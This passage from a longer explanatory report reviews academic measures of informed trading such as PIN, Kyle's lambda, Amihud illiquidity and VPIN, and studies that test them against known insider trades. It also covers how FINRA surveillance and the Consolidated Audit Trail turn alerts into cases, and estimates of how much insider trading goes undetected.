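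Duarte and Young (2009), in *Why is PIN priced?*, examined a finding that PIN helps explain differences in stocks' average returns. One interpretation was that investors demand extra return for the risk of trading against better-informed people. Duarte and Young split PIN into a part related to private information and a part related to illiquidity (how hard a stock is to trade), and found that only the illiquidity part helped explain returns. A high PIN can therefore come from trading conditions unrelated to private information.

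PIN can indicate private news even on a day when buys and sells are equal. Suppose the stock in the example has 700 of each. The model assumes that ordinary order counts vary very little, with a standard deviation of only about 22 around an average of 500, so these counts are almost impossible without private news. They are also unlikely with good news, when the model's averages are 800 buys and 500 sells, but much more likely than without news. The model therefore assigns a probability close to one to private news.

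Duarte, Hu and Young (2016), in *What does the PIN model identify as private information?*, estimated the probability of informed trading (PIN) model for stocks on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2012 and calculated the model's probability that each day had private news. Turnover, defined as buys plus sells, accounted for about 65% of the variation in these probabilities that their regressions explained. In data simulated from the model, however, turnover explained little more once they had controlled for the imbalance between buys and sells.

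For the median stock since 2002, the PIN model classified about 85% of days the same way as a crude rule that assumes private news arrives whenever turnover is above its annual average and never otherwise. But turnover also rises when investors disagree, rebalance their portfolios or trade for tax reasons.

In *A comparison of some structural models of private information arrival* (2018), the same researchers found that the variance of actual buys and sells was about 550 times what the PIN model implied. Duarte and Young's adjusted model fit better but still tracked turnover closely. Two alternatives tracked turnover much less closely. One let the level of ordinary trading vary more freely, and the other used returns as well as order flow.

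There is also a theoretical reason to look at prices. In *Identifying Information Asymmetry in Securities Markets*, Back, Crotty and Li (2017) modeled market makers who expect more private information in one stock than in another. The market makers make the first stock more expensive to trade, so its insiders trade less. The two stocks can then have the same pattern of orders despite very different amounts of private information. In that case an analyst can't tell them apart from order flow alone, however well it is modeled.

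Back and colleagues also cite results that cast doubt on using PIN to find insider trading. Researchers found higher PINs for US Treasury bills than for individual stocks, although private information about Treasury bills is presumably rare. PIN also fell before merger announcements, when insiders have most to gain, and was higher after earnings announcements than before them. Easley and other supporters of PIN replied that it describes a stock rather than a particular week, so such event studies misuse it. This is reasonable, but it also means that the original PIN cannot be used to flag insider trading around individual announcements.

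### Amihud's daily measure

λ and PIN need detailed records of trades. Amihud (2002), in *Illiquidity and stock returns*, proposed a much simpler measure that needs only daily returns and trading volumes:

Illiquidity = average of |Rₜ| / (dollar volume)ₜ

Here |Rₜ| is the day's absolute return. A stock that moves 1% on $5 million of trading has an illiquidity of 0.2% per million dollars for that day. The measure is a rough substitute for λ, with total volume in place of net buying.

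An insider's purchase can raise or lower measured illiquidity. Suppose it adds $500,000 to the $5 million of volume. If the day's rise grows from 1% to 1.3%, measured illiquidity increases to about 0.24% per million dollars. If the rise grows only to 1.05%, illiquidity falls to about 0.19%, because volume grew by 10% and the price move by only 5%. *Do prices reveal the presence of informed trading?* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2012) tested λ, PIN and Amihud's measure on trades by investors with valuable private information, and found that all three indicated a lower level of informed trading when those investors were buying.

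### VPIN

By 2010, computers were trading so fast, and splitting orders into so many pieces, that the number of trades in a day was a poor measure of how many people wanted to buy or sell. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara therefore designed the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading (VPIN), which uses volume instead of trade counts. They wanted to measure how "toxic" order flow was, meaning how likely market makers were to lose money on it without realizing.

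In the version from 2012, the calculation has four steps:

1. Divide trading into buckets of equal volume V, each a fiftieth of an average day's volume. A busy day fills more than 50 buckets.
2. Split each minute's volume into buys and sells according to how the price moved. With no change, the split is half and half. If the price rose by one standard deviation, 84% of the volume counts as buying.
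3. Take the difference between buying and selling volume in each bucket, ignoring its sign.
4. Average this difference over the last n buckets, usually 50, and divide by V.

VPIN = sum of |buys − sells| over n buckets / (n × V)

If buckets hold 40,000 contracts and the average imbalance is 9,200, VPIN is 23%. That is about the average Easley and colleagues found for the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract on the US share index.

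VPIN uses a very broad definition of information, which includes anything that affects prices over the next few minutes, such as a rush by investors to hedge. A high VPIN in index futures is therefore not evidence that anyone has inside information about a company.

VPIN is also too coarse to pick out one insider's purchase. In a stock that trades two million shares a day, a purchase of 20,000 shares would change VPIN by about one percentage point, and would lower it if sales otherwise exceeded purchases. Easley and colleagues ran the E-mini calculation 1,000 times, changing only the starting minute, and the results typically differed by about 1.5 percentage points.

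### The dispute over the flash crash

VPIN became well known because of the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and rebounded in one afternoon. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, reported that VPIN had shown order flow becoming more toxic in the hours and days before the collapse. They argued that the crash might have been avoided if market makers had stayed in the market, and proposed a tradable VPIN contract to help them manage their risks.

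Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from E-mini trades and disputed that it had warned of the crash. VPIN was high just before the crash, but it had been higher on 26 earlier days since January 2008, or about once a month. It reached its record high only after the crash. The newer version of VPIN had exceeded its pre-crash level on 49 earlier days.

Andersen and Bondarenko also argued that VPIN rises mechanically when trading speeds up. The original version counted all of a minute's volume as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. Suppose each minute's direction is a coin toss. If a bucket takes 20 minutes to fill, most of the imbalances cancel out and VPIN averages about 18%. If trading is ten times as fast, the bucket fills in two minutes and VPIN averages 50%, even though buying and selling are just as random as before. When they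 replaced the one-minute intervals with blocks of equal volume, the link between VPIN and volatility turned negative.

Easley and colleagues replied in their own *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2012) that the critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate" and conclusions that Easley's group had never drawn. The published rejoinder, *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), added that independent research and some of the critics' own results refuted the claim that VPIN doesn't work.

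The complaint about methodology has some merit, since much of the critique concerns VPIN's original method of classifying trades, which had already been replaced. But Andersen and Bondarenko also tested the replacement and reached similar conclusions. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), they reported that VPIN did not improve volatility forecasts once they controlled for current volume and volatility. This finding is more damaging, because anyone can observe volume and volatility without calculating VPIN.

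### Who the measures were built for

Economists developed most of these measures to study markets, and none of them began as a tool for catching insiders:

| Measure | Data it needs | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse-selection part of the spread | Trades and quotes | Explaining why market makers charge a spread |
| Kyle's lambda | Price changes and net buying | Studying how private information enters prices |
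| PIN | Daily counts of buys and sells | Comparing informed trading across stocks and explaining their spreads |
| Amihud illiquidity | Daily returns and dollar volume | Testing whether investors earn more when trading is harder |
| VPIN | Prices and volumes at short intervals | Warning market makers and exchanges about toxic order flow |

VPIN came closest to being a commercial product. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, who developed it, applied for a patent and disclosed a financial interest in it. They suggested that regulators could use it to decide when to slow or halt trading, which is a very different task from finding an insider.

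It is less clear whether regulators use any of these measures to flag individuals. In *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, Ahern (2018) had to allow for the possibility that the measures influence which cases the SEC finds. He describes SONAR, a FINRA program that monitors news, company filings and market data for suspicious trades, but doesn't link it to λ, PIN or VPIN. In their standard form, these measures use market-level data, so even when accurate they would identify only a stock and a period.

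## Tests against trades known to be informed, 1992 to 2020

To test whether spreads, Kyle's lambda or PIN detect informed trading, researchers need a set of trades by people who demonstrably knew something the market didn't. Such sets are rare because market-level data don't record who traded or what they knew. According to Ahern, most researchers relied on assumptions instead. For example, they assumed that private information matters more in family-controlled companies or companies that had lost analyst coverage, and checked whether a measure was higher there. When a measure fails such a test, either the measure or the assumption may be wrong.

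A few researchers found better evidence in court records, SEC complaints and compulsory disclosures, which identify informed trades directly. The standard measures did badly on most of them.

### Two takeovers in the 1980s

Cornell and Sirri (1992), in *The Reaction of Investors and Stock Prices to Insider Trading*, used court records to identify insiders' purchases of shares in Campbell Taggart, a bakery company, before the brewer Anheuser-Busch bid for it in 1982. The purchases moved the price, as expected. But other people's trading also increased, the stock became easier to trade while the insiders were active, and all the insiders got unusually good prices for their orders. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, by contrast, market makers widen the spread when more of their customers are informed.

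Chakravarty and McConnell (1999), in *Does Insider Trading Really Move Stock Prices?*, doubted that insiders' purchases affect prices any differently from other purchases. They used the trading records of Ivan Boesky, a speculator in takeover stocks. Boesky bought 1.7 million shares of the food company Carnation in the summer of 1984, before Nestlé announced a bid, and later admitted that he had acted on illegally obtained information. Carnation's price rose 26% that summer. Chakravarty and McConnell estimated how the hourly return varied with Boesky's purchases, other people's purchases and other people's sales, and could not distinguish the effect of Boesky's purchases from that of other people's purchases.

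Neither Cornell and Sirri nor Meulbroek had made this comparison. The 3% abnormal return that Meulbroek found on insiders' trading days may therefore be no larger than heavy buying by anyone would have produced. That would fit Kyle's model, in which market makers can't tell an insider's orders from a noise trader's. But one stock over one summer is too little evidence to rule out a modest difference between the price effects of insiders' buying and other traders' buying.

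The Carnation data also show a weakness of order imbalance, which would have indicated net selling on days when Boesky bought. On those days, trades that appeared to come from impatient sellers averaged 25,680 shares an hour, and those from impatient buyers averaged 23,960.

### Activist investors

Activist investors buy a large stake in a company and then press its managers for changes. In the period that Collin-Dufresne and Fos studied, anyone who acquired more than 5% of a US company's shares and wanted to influence its management had to file a Schedule 13D with the SEC within ten days. The form lists the investor's trades over the previous 60 days, so it shows afterwards when an informed trader was buying.

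These investors' private information is mostly about their own plans, so their trading is legal. The information is also valuable, since the target's shares beat the market by about 6% on average from ten days before the filing to one day after it.

Collin-Dufresne and Fos studied 3,126 filings by activist investors from 1994 to 2010 in the 2015 published version of their paper. On days when the activists traded, they accounted for about a quarter of the volume, and the stock beat the market by an average of 0.64%. It lagged by 0.04% on days when they didn't trade. Measures of price impact and illiquidity should rise with informed trading, but both were lower when the activists traded. Measured price impact was about 30% below average on those days, and in an earlier version of the paper, with 1,725 filings, Amihud's illiquidity measure was more than 45% lower.

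One of Fos's two explanations is that activists choose when to buy. The amount of uninformed trading varies, and busy periods tend to last, so an investor with weeks to spare can wait for one. In Kyle's model, doubling uninformed trading doubles the insider's best order and halves price impact (λ). An analyst comparing two such days would therefore find lower price impact on the day with more informed buying. The insider bought more that day because the extra uninformed trading had lowered price impact.

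The other explanation is that activists often use limit orders, which are offers to trade at a set price or better. A buyer who posts a limit order at the bid waits for a seller to accept it, and so collects the bid-ask spread instead of paying it. Because the trade happens at the bid, analysts would usually record the purchase as a sale. The models behind the standard measures mostly assume that informed traders want their orders filled immediately.

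Both tactics take time. Someone who learns at noon that a company will publish poor earnings at four o'clock can't wait for a busy week, and may not be able to wait for a buyer to accept a limit order. The information horizon is the time between when a trader receives inside information and when it is published. Collin-Dufresne and Fos limited their conclusion to long-lived information, and suggested that the measures might work better when the horizon is short.

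### More than 5,000 illegal trades

Activists, unlike most insiders, can decide, within limits, when their private information becomes public. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2019), in *Chasing private information*, studied illegal trading, using more than 5,000 trades in shares and options from SEC cases. An earlier draft, *Chasing Private Information* (2017), describes the sample in detail. The trades came from 453 cases and involved 615 companies. Slightly more than half of the events were takeovers and mergers, and the median trade came seven days before the news. On the days they traded, insiders accounted for about 10% of the volume in shares and more than 30% of the volume in options.

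For each company, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta compared the day of an insider's trade with a period 21 to 35 trading days earlier. They also subtracted the average for companies of similar size in the same industry, to remove changes that affected the whole group.

Volume and volatility were abnormally high when insiders traded, and prices tended to move in the direction the inside information implied. Spreads were 10% narrower than usual in shares and 20% narrower in options. The volume result is less certain than the spread result, because abnormal share volume was not statistically significant in the draft's main test. Of the nine share-based measures in the draft, only the day's price range changed significantly in the direction theory predicts. Order imbalance and Amihud's measure both fell.

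Options gave clearer signals. Option volume and implied volatility (the amount of future price movement that an option's price allows for) both rose. The most robust indicator was the ratio of option volume to share volume, which rose before both takeovers and earnings announcements. None of the share-based measures was abnormal before earnings announcements.

Insiders have good reason to buy options. Jami's contracts gave him the right to buy 260,000 shares of Semrush, at the standard 100 shares per contract, and cost about half as much as the 50,000 shares he bought outright. Options on a single company trade much less than its shares, so one person's purchases make up more of the total volume. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found the strongest effects in contracts that had 10 to 60 days left and would pay off only if the price moved. The ratio still rose after they removed the insiders' own trades,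 though by less. Other people must have been buying options too, perhaps because they had noticed the insiders or heard the same rumor.

As with Meulbroek's sample, the SEC may have found these insiders because the market looked abnormal when they traded. If so, the measures would appear to work simply because regulators use them. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta checked this with the SEC's whistleblower program, which Congress created in 2010 to pay people for original information about violations. Of the 166 cases in their sample filed from 2011 to 2015, 37 came through the program, so a person's report led the SEC to them. If screening of market data explained the results, the measures should have been closer to normal in those 37 cases.

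Seven of the nine share-based measures and all the option-based ones showed no significant difference between the two groups. This is reassuring, but a test with only 37 cases could easily miss a moderate difference. A second check was stronger because it used the full sample. It compared cases involving many companies with cases involving one or two, because investigators usually find the later trades in a many-company case by going through a suspect's accounts, not by noticing each stock separately. The two kinds of case looked no different on 20 of 22 measures.

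The draft also reports that skilled insiders were harder to detect. About half of the traders worked in finance or were senior executives, and most measures changed less when they traded. Abnormal volume was significant only for the other half.

### Ahern's test of urgency

Ahern directly tested whether the information horizon matters. He collected 410 events at 312 companies from cases that the SEC and the Department of Justice filed between 2009 and 2013. Of these events, 52% were takeovers or mergers and 28% were earnings news. For each event, he examined every trading day from 120 days to two days before the announcement. Known insiders traded on 4.6% of the roughly 48,000 days he examined.

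In the last 40 days before good news, prices rose by about 8%, and by the end insiders were trading in around 30% of the events. Volume also rose, but spreads, order imbalance and λ stayed flat or fell slightly.

Ahern then used regressions to control for other explanations. Some stocks always have wide spreads, so he included event fixed effects, which compare each day only with other days before the same announcement. Insider trading and trading conditions may also both change as an announcement approaches, without one causing the other, so he included event-day fixed effects, which compare each event with the average event the same number of days before the announcement. With both sets of controls, no measure reliably predicted insider trading.

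The next step was to add urgency, which Ahern defined as 1 divided by the number of days left until the announcement. It is 0.05 with 20 days left and 0.5 with two. The regression, leaving out the control variables, was:

Insider trading = α + β × illiquidity + φ × urgency + ψ × (illiquidity × urgency)

The insider trading variable equals 1 on days when a known insider traded and 0 otherwise, and illiquidity is the illiquidity measure being tested. The effect of illiquidity is β + ψ × urgency, so it can change sign as time runs out.

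For most measures, the link with insider trading depended on urgency. With urgency at zero, a spread one standard deviation wider than usual lowered the chance of insider trading by 0.6 percentage points. With urgency one standard deviation higher, the same widening raised the chance by 0.6 points. Ahern reports the difference between these effects, 1.2 points, as 26% of the average chance of 4.6%. A regulator could use only the 0.6-point increase, which is half of that difference.

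Ahern acknowledges that this version treats a trader who has known a secret for months the same as one who learned it yesterday. In a stricter version, he measured urgency by the time from the original leak to the announcement, which averaged four days in the more urgent half of the events and 43 days in the rest. Jami, who had eight trading days between the conversation with his spouse and Adobe's announcement, would fall just inside the urgent half. The effects were about half as large as before, but several measures still predicted insider trading when the horizon was short.

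Which measures passed depends on the version of the paper:

| Version | Robust for short-lived information | Robust for long-lived information |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper, February 2018 | Absolute order imbalance; autocorrelation of order flow | None |
| Published paper, 2020 | Absolute order imbalance; effective spread | None |

Absolute order imbalance is the absolute difference between the number of buys and sells, as a share of all trades. It passed in both versions. The autocorrelation of order flow measures how often a buy follows a buy and a sell follows a sell. In urgent events, a lower value was associated with more insider trading. The effective spread is twice the gap between the price a trader pays and the midpoint of the bid and ask.

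The published abstract doesn't mention autocorrelation. In the working paper, Ahern was wary of the effective spread because spreads were more closely linked to insider trading in cases that FINRA had helped to investigate. He suspected that FINRA's monitoring program used something similar to spreads, which would make them look better than they are. Because the ranking changed between versions of the paper, it is weak support for any measure except order imbalance. Kyle's lambda was also fragile, since only two of the eight ways Ahern calculated it passed the stricter test.

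The results make sense if insiders reveal themselves by trading in a hurry. A trader with a day to act has to accept the prices on offer, whatever the trading conditions, and the one-sided buying gives market makers a chance to notice. A trader with six weeks can spread the purchases over busy days and wait for sellers to accept their price, so any link between illiquidity and insider trading disappears or reverses.

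The traders' occupations fit this explanation. In urgent events, λ rose with the trading of fund managers and analysts, who tend to make large trades. In events with long horizons, analysts and corporate managers were the most likely to trade when λ was low. Low-level employees and small business owners traded just as much whether λ was high or low.

Even the successful measures are far from ready to be used for detecting insider trading. Every event in Ahern's sample involved insider trading, so his regressions show only which days before those announcements were more likely to include it. They can't show how often a wide spread or a large imbalance would produce a false positive before announcements that no insider had traded on.

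### A few hours to trade

The informed trades with the shortest horizons were based on stolen earnings reports. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers broke into three companies that distribute press releases and sold the unpublished reports to a group of traders. Companies usually uploaded their reports around midday and published them after the market closed, so the traders had a few hours to trade. In *Price Revelation from Insider Trading*, Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2019) compared earnings announcements that passed through a hacked distributor with those that passed through one the hackers couldn't access at the time.

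The overnight reaction to a given earnings surprise was 15% weaker when the report had been exposed, because some of the news was already in the price. Volume, volatility, and effective and realized spreads were higher in the hours before publication. (The realized spread is what market makers keep from the effective spread after the price has moved against them.) Order imbalance, VPIN, Kyle's lambda and Amihud's measure did not detect the informed trading.

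The spread results agree with Ahern's published paper, but order imbalance failed, which contradicts both versions of his paper. It may have failed partly because Akey and colleagues had to count every exposed announcement as a possible case. The traders probably ignored many of these announcements, which dilutes any effect. Some of the traders also used contracts for difference, which may not reach the stock market as ordinary purchases or sales.

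### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears when the studies are put in order of how long the traders had:

| Study | Informed traders | Time available | Measured trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collin-Dufresne and Fos | Activist investors | Weeks, partly under their control | Lower |
| Ahern, less urgent half | Illegal insiders | 43 days on average | No reliable link |
| Kacperczyk and Pagnotta | Illegal insiders | Seven days from the median trade to the news | Lower |
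| Ahern, more urgent half | Illegal insiders | Four days on average | Higher |
| Akey and colleagues | Buyers of stolen earnings reports | A few hours | Spreads higher, lambda unchanged |

In a later version of the working paper, Ahern adds that the activists show the same pattern. The negative link between their trading and illiquidity was weaker when they were short of time.

Kacperczyk and Pagnotta concluded that timing could not fully explain the lower illiquidity. They looked separately at insiders who had received their information no more than three trading days before the news and so had little chance to choose when to trade. For this group, spreads were no longer clearly lower, but Amihud's measure still was. In the full sample, the fall in illiquidity came almost entirely from smaller companies, and Kacperczyk and Pagnotta suspected that insiders in those stocks were using limit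 orders.

Differences in method probably explain part of the conflict. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta did not use event-day fixed effects, so a general change in trading conditions in the last weeks before an announcement could look like an effect of insider trading. In Ahern's data, λ was significantly lower when insiders traded more, but not after he added these fixed effects. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta also dropped trades made less than four days before a scheduled announcement, to avoid mistaking people betting on the results for insiders. This removed many of the most urgent trades, since earnings dates are normally scheduled. Their short-horizon group must have consisted mainly of trades before takeovers and other unscheduled news.

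Trading volume has the most consistent record. It was higher on insiders' trading days in Ahern's regressions, even with both sets of fixed effects, in Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's published results, and in the hacking study. Activists were also more likely to buy when market-wide volume was high. The reason probably depends on the trader's horizon, since hurried traders add to volume while patient ones look for days when it is already high. On those days most of the extra volume comes from other people, so a regulator who investigated every high-volume day would find mostly innocent traders.

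### Insiders nobody caught

Apart from the activists and the hacking study, this evidence comes from insiders whom regulators caught. The two exceptions are especially useful because activists had to disclose their trades whether or not anybody suspected them, and Akey and colleagues chose their cases by which distributor had been hacked. Measured trading costs fell when activists had weeks to buy, and spreads rose when traders had only hours. Ahern found a similar contrast among insiders who were caught, so selection alone is unlikely to have produced it.

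Selection may still make insiders look more visible in market data than they are. The whistleblower check compares two groups of caught insiders, and an insider who acts alone and tells nobody is unlikely to appear in either. Undetected insiders probably also trade less than the 10% of share volume that Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found. They may be more skilled too, and if skilled insiders were harder to see even among those the SEC caught, the ones it missed were probably harder still.

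The option signals may work well only for finding careless insiders. Ahern left options out of his study because sophisticated insiders seem to avoid them. The SEC has treated purchases of short-dated options that pay off only after a large price move as strong evidence of insider trading, so insiders who know how cases are built have reason not to make such trades.

These studies may also be biased in the other direction, because the days they treat as normal may include trades by insiders whom nobody identified. That would make the measures look less sensitive than they are. Ahern considers this a small problem in his data, since investigators who find one insider before an announcement usually search the surrounding days for others. The problem could be larger for Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, whose comparison period ended 21 trading days before the trade. By then, some people may already have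 known about the takeovers that took longer to negotiate.

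## How surveillance turns an alert into a case, and how much it misses

Many US insider trading cases begin at FINRA, which the stock and options exchanges contract to monitor trading. In 2023 it sent more than 450 insider trading referrals to the SEC and other regulators, according to FINRA's *Insider Trading Detection* (2024), an interview with two of its managers. About 65 people at FINRA work on insider trading and front running, which is trading ahead of a customer's order.

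### From a takeover announcement to a guilty plea

In February 2023, BP announced that it would buy TravelCenters of America, and TravelCenters' shares rose by more than 70%. Tyler Loudon, whose wife worked on the deal at BP, had bought 46,000 shares beforehand, after overhearing her calls while they were both working from home. He made $1.76 million. In *FINRA Plays a Vital Role in Exposing Insider Trading*, Braine, who runs FINRA's insider trading program, describes how the case developed.

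A typical investigation goes like this:

1. FINRA looks each day for news that has moved the price of a company's securities significantly, then examines the earlier trading in its shares, options and bonds.
2. Analysts narrow down the trades before the news, sometimes millions of them, to the most suspicious accounts, much as the FCA does for its anomalous-trading ratio.
3. FINRA gets the account holders' names and backgrounds from their brokers. It asks the companies for a chronology of the deal and a list of everyone who knew about it, including outside lawyers and bankers.
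4. Investigators look for connections between the traders and the people who knew. They use social media, for example, and check who lives near whom.
5. If the trading still looks suspicious, FINRA sends the SEC or another authority a referral of 10 to 30 pages. Investigations take about six to eight months.
6. The SEC can subpoena phone records, messages and testimony from anyone, whereas FINRA can compel evidence only from brokers and their staff. The SEC then decides whether to sue, and prosecutors decide whether to bring criminal charges.

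Market data are enough for FINRA to list suspicious accounts, but not to establish which account holders traded on inside information. Some may just have been lucky, and the orders don't show who knew someone at BP.

FINRA's requests to the companies exposed Loudon. His wife complained to a colleague about how much FINRA was asking for, and told Loudon about the conversation. A week later he confessed to her. She told her supervisor, BP's outside lawyers called FINRA, and within a few days FINRA had referred Loudon to the SEC and the FBI. He pleaded guilty.

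Braine doesn't say whether FINRA had picked out Loudon's account before he confessed. A 70% jump on takeover news was reason enough to investigate, regardless of who had been buying. The case is therefore weak evidence that market data can identify an insider, though it is good evidence that FINRA's questions work.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

FINRA uses the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to find suspicious accounts. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build it. Before CAT, regulators had to combine records from several systems and could not practically follow an order as brokers split it and sent it to different markets. FINRA's managers say CAT's records arrive almost in real time, and that they no longer have to ask brokers for trading records covering a limited period.

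The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) explains how CAT tracks customers without storing their Social Security numbers. The broker converts each number into a code and submits only the code. A separate part of CAT then converts the code into an identifier, which regulators use to track the customer and the broker never sees.

The identifier belongs to the customer, so several trading agents that one person runs would normally share it. It doesn't connect people who trade through each other's accounts. In a case FINRA's managers describe, the head of the technology company Arista Networks bought options in the accounts of a relative and an associate. He later settled.

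The SEC removed customers' names from CAT in two stages. In February 2025 it stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for people with US taxpayer numbers. In January 2026 it extended this to foreign customers and companies, and approved deleting the details CAT already held. CFO Brew's *SEC eliminates collection of names, addresses from Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reported a warning that the first change would make it harder for regulators to understand suspicious activity. Mark Uyeda, then the SEC's acting chairman, replied that the agency had "more than sufficient investigative tools".

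Having to ask a broker for a name probably adds little time to a six-month investigation. It matters more when FINRA searches many accounts at once. To find traders who live near an insider, for instance, FINRA needs addresses, which it now has to get from brokers.

In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data, but Congress, rather than the industry, would pay for the system. The SEC is accepting comments until January 25, 2027.

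### Many alerts, few cases

In 2015 Nasdaq's surveillance team reviewed 387,260 alerts and sent FINRA 689 referrals, about one for every 560 alerts, according to MarketWatch's *How Nasdaq Watches for Insider Trading*. Many of the alerts were unrelated to insider trading, because the team also looked for market manipulation and technical faults. FINRA referred about 421 instances of potential insider trading to the SEC that year, based on its own surveillance as well as referrals and tips.

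The 2023 figure of more than 450 is only slightly higher. FINRA's more recent totals combine insider trading with other kinds of misconduct. The table uses FINRA's *Key Statistics* for 2020 to 2024 and FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) for 2025:

| Year | Market events processed per day | Referrals for all kinds of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 315 billion | 1,781 |
| 2021 | 337 billion | 1,651 |
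| 2022 | 521 billion | 1,615 |
| 2023 | 546 billion | 1,935 |
| 2024 | 716 billion | 1,369 |
| 2025 | 885 billion | 1,729 |

The number of market events almost tripled in five years, while FINRA's referrals showed no clear trend in number. FINRA may be using the extra data to make better referrals.

Most referrals don't lead to charges. The SEC prosecutes about 50 insider trading cases a year, according to *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?* (Patel and Putniņš, 2021). That is roughly one for every eight referrals at the 2015 rate, though the comparison is rough because one case can combine several referrals and some cases start without one. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC brought only 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2026. A referral that doesn't lead to charges may concern an innocent trader or a guilty one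 against whom the SEC lacked proof, and the published counts don't separate the two.

### Tips and widening investigations

Some investigations start with a tip instead of a price movement. By the end of 2016, the SEC's whistleblower program had received more than 14,000 tips, roughly 1,000 of them about insider trading. FINRA also gets tips from the public and from brokers' customers.

Other cases start from existing ones. Sean Stewart, a banker at J.P. Morgan, tipped his father about a deal. When FINRA asked the bank about the father's trading, Stewart said his father had decided to trade on his own. Stewart then moved to another firm and tipped his father about three more deals. This time a friend of his father placed the trades, which made about $1 million.

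The friend's account would have been harder to link to Stewart because it had no family connection to him. But FINRA's first inquiry had already led the SEC and the FBI to investigate. The friend became a government witness and secretly recorded the father, who said that Stewart had been angry with him for ignoring one tip and had told him, "I handed you this on a silver platter." Stewart was convicted and served two years in prison.

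### Estimating the cases nobody found

Patel and Putniņš tried to estimate the full number of cases, including undetected ones, with detection-controlled estimation, a method that economists have also used to study tax evasion. It combines two probabilities for each announcement:

- V is the probability that someone traded on inside information before it.
- D is the probability that such trading led to detection and prosecution.

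An announcement without a prosecution may be clean, or it may be a missed case. The data therefore reveal only the product of the two probabilities:

Probability of prosecution = V × D

Probability of no prosecution = 1 − V × D

If 5% of mergers lead to prosecutions, insider trading could occur in 20% of mergers (V) and be detected and prosecuted in 25% of those cases (D), or V could be 50% and D 10%. To estimate V and D separately, researchers need variables that affect one but not the other. Patel and Putniņš assumed that an insider's decision to trade depends on how easy the stock is to trade and how valuable the news is, measured by the price reaction on announcement day. They assumed that detection depends on abnormal prices and volumes the day before the news, regulators' budgets, and the number of prosecutions over the following year. If prosecutions rise when budgets grow, while the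 stocks and the news stay much the same, the model attributes the rise to better detection.

V and D are both logistic functions, which turn a weighted sum of such variables into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers chose the weights that made the actual pattern of prosecutions most likely. Their data covered US announcements from 1996 to 2016, including 365 mergers and 88 earnings announcements with prosecuted insider trading. The latest version of the paper, from December 2021, gives these results:

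| | Mergers | Earnings announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share with insider trading (V) | 19.8% | 5.1% |
| 95% confidence interval for V | 16.2% to 22.8% | 3.1% to 8.9% |
| Estimated chance of detection and prosecution (D) | 13.8% | 14.3% |
| V × D, from the averages above | 2.7% | 0.72% |
| Actual share with prosecutions | 5.4% | 0.05% |

These are the sources of the paper's headline estimates: insider trading before about one in five mergers and one in 20 earnings announcements.

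The last two rows should roughly match. Patel and Putniņš consider the model well calibrated, and for mergers they put the predicted share of prosecutions at 3% to 4%, fairly close to the actual share. For earnings announcements, they note only that the predicted and actual shares are both below 1%, but the predicted share is about 13 times the actual one. If 5.1% of earnings announcements involved insider trading, the 88 prosecutions would cover about one in 94 of those announcements, not one in seven.

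The mismatch may come from how Patel and Putniņš sampled the data. To save computing time, they estimated the model on samples in which 10% of announcements had prosecutions, which is nearly twice the real share for mergers but about 185 times the real share for earnings announcements. Such heavy oversampling usually inflates estimated probabilities unless researchers correct for it, and the paper's likelihood formula contains no correction. The one-in-20 estimate is therefore much less reliable than the one-in-five estimate.

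Both estimates also depend on assumptions about what affects V and D, and two of these are doubtful. FINRA starts from news that has moved a price, so a large reaction on the day of the announcement makes detection more likely as well as the information more valuable. An insider's own buying can also cause the abnormal price and volume the day before, but the model treats these only as things that attract regulators' attention. Relaxing the restrictions one at a time changed the results little, but this is only partly reassuring because the others remained in place each time. The model also assumes that insider trading really happened in every prosecuted case.

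Patel and Putniņš ran two further checks, with mixed results. They compared their yearly estimates with the number of informal inquiries regulators opened and found correlations of about 0.3. They call these correlations strong, but with 21 years of data, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance.

They also split the announcements into those with high and low estimated chances of insider trading, expecting more abnormal trading in the high group. Earnings announcements in the high group did have more abnormal volume beforehand, $23 million over five days compared with $6 million in the low group. Before mergers, however, the high group had less abnormal volume and a smaller price rise, 2.8% compared with 4.6% in the low group. The researchers point out that the high group contained smaller companies. This could explain the lower dollar volume, but not so easily the smaller price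 rise.

If the estimate that one in five mergers involves insider trading is about right, regulators missed or could not prove most of it. The model's estimate of D implies that about 86% of cases escaped prosecution. Comparing actual prosecutions with the estimated number of mergers involving insider trading puts that share at about 72%.

According to the model, prosecution was also more likely when prices and volumes were abnormal the day before the news. This supports the suspicion that studies of caught insiders make insider trading look more visible than it is.

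Detection seems to have improved over time. For mergers, the estimated chance of detection rose from 5% in 1996 to 30% in 2007, before falling to about 10% during the financial crisis. For earnings announcements, it roughly tripled after the whistleblower program began in 2010. The model estimates the program's effect by comparing the years before and after July 2010, so the estimate would include the effect of anything else that improved detection at about the same time.

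### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a regulator tests 2,000 announcements, and 5% of them are tainted by insider trading. The test catches half of the tainted announcements and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These error rates are illustrative.

- Of the 100 tainted announcements, the test flags 50.
- Of the 1,900 innocent announcements, it flags 95.

The regulator now has 145 flags, of which only 50, or 34%, are correct. It has also missed 50 real cases. The same test does much better or worse with a different base rate:

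| Base rate | Tainted and flagged | Innocent and flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 9% |
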